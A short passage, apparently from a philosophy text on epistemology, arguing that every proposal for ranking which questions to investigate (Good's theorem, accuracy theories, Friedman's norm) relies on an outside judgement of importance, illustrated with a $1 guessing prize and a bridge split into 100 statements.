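Most choices between questions aren't like this. Take any two questions where learning the answer to either would leave the other uncertain. Someone who wins $1 for correctly guessing the answer to one of them gains more by looking up that one than the other. So whichever question a standard ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for an agent with the same credences and evidence whose prize is for the other question.

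Treating all statements equally still requires a judgement about which questions matter, because someone has to choose the list of statements. A question about one bridge can be written as a single statement or as 100 statements about its separate load cases, and the bridge gets 100 times as much weight in the second case.

None of the proposals ranks unrelated questions without an outside judgement of importance. In Good's theorem and the attention-cycles test, that judgement enters through the payoffs. In the accuracy theories, it enters through the list of statements or the line between interesting and boring ones, and in Friedman's norm, through what the inquirer wants to know.
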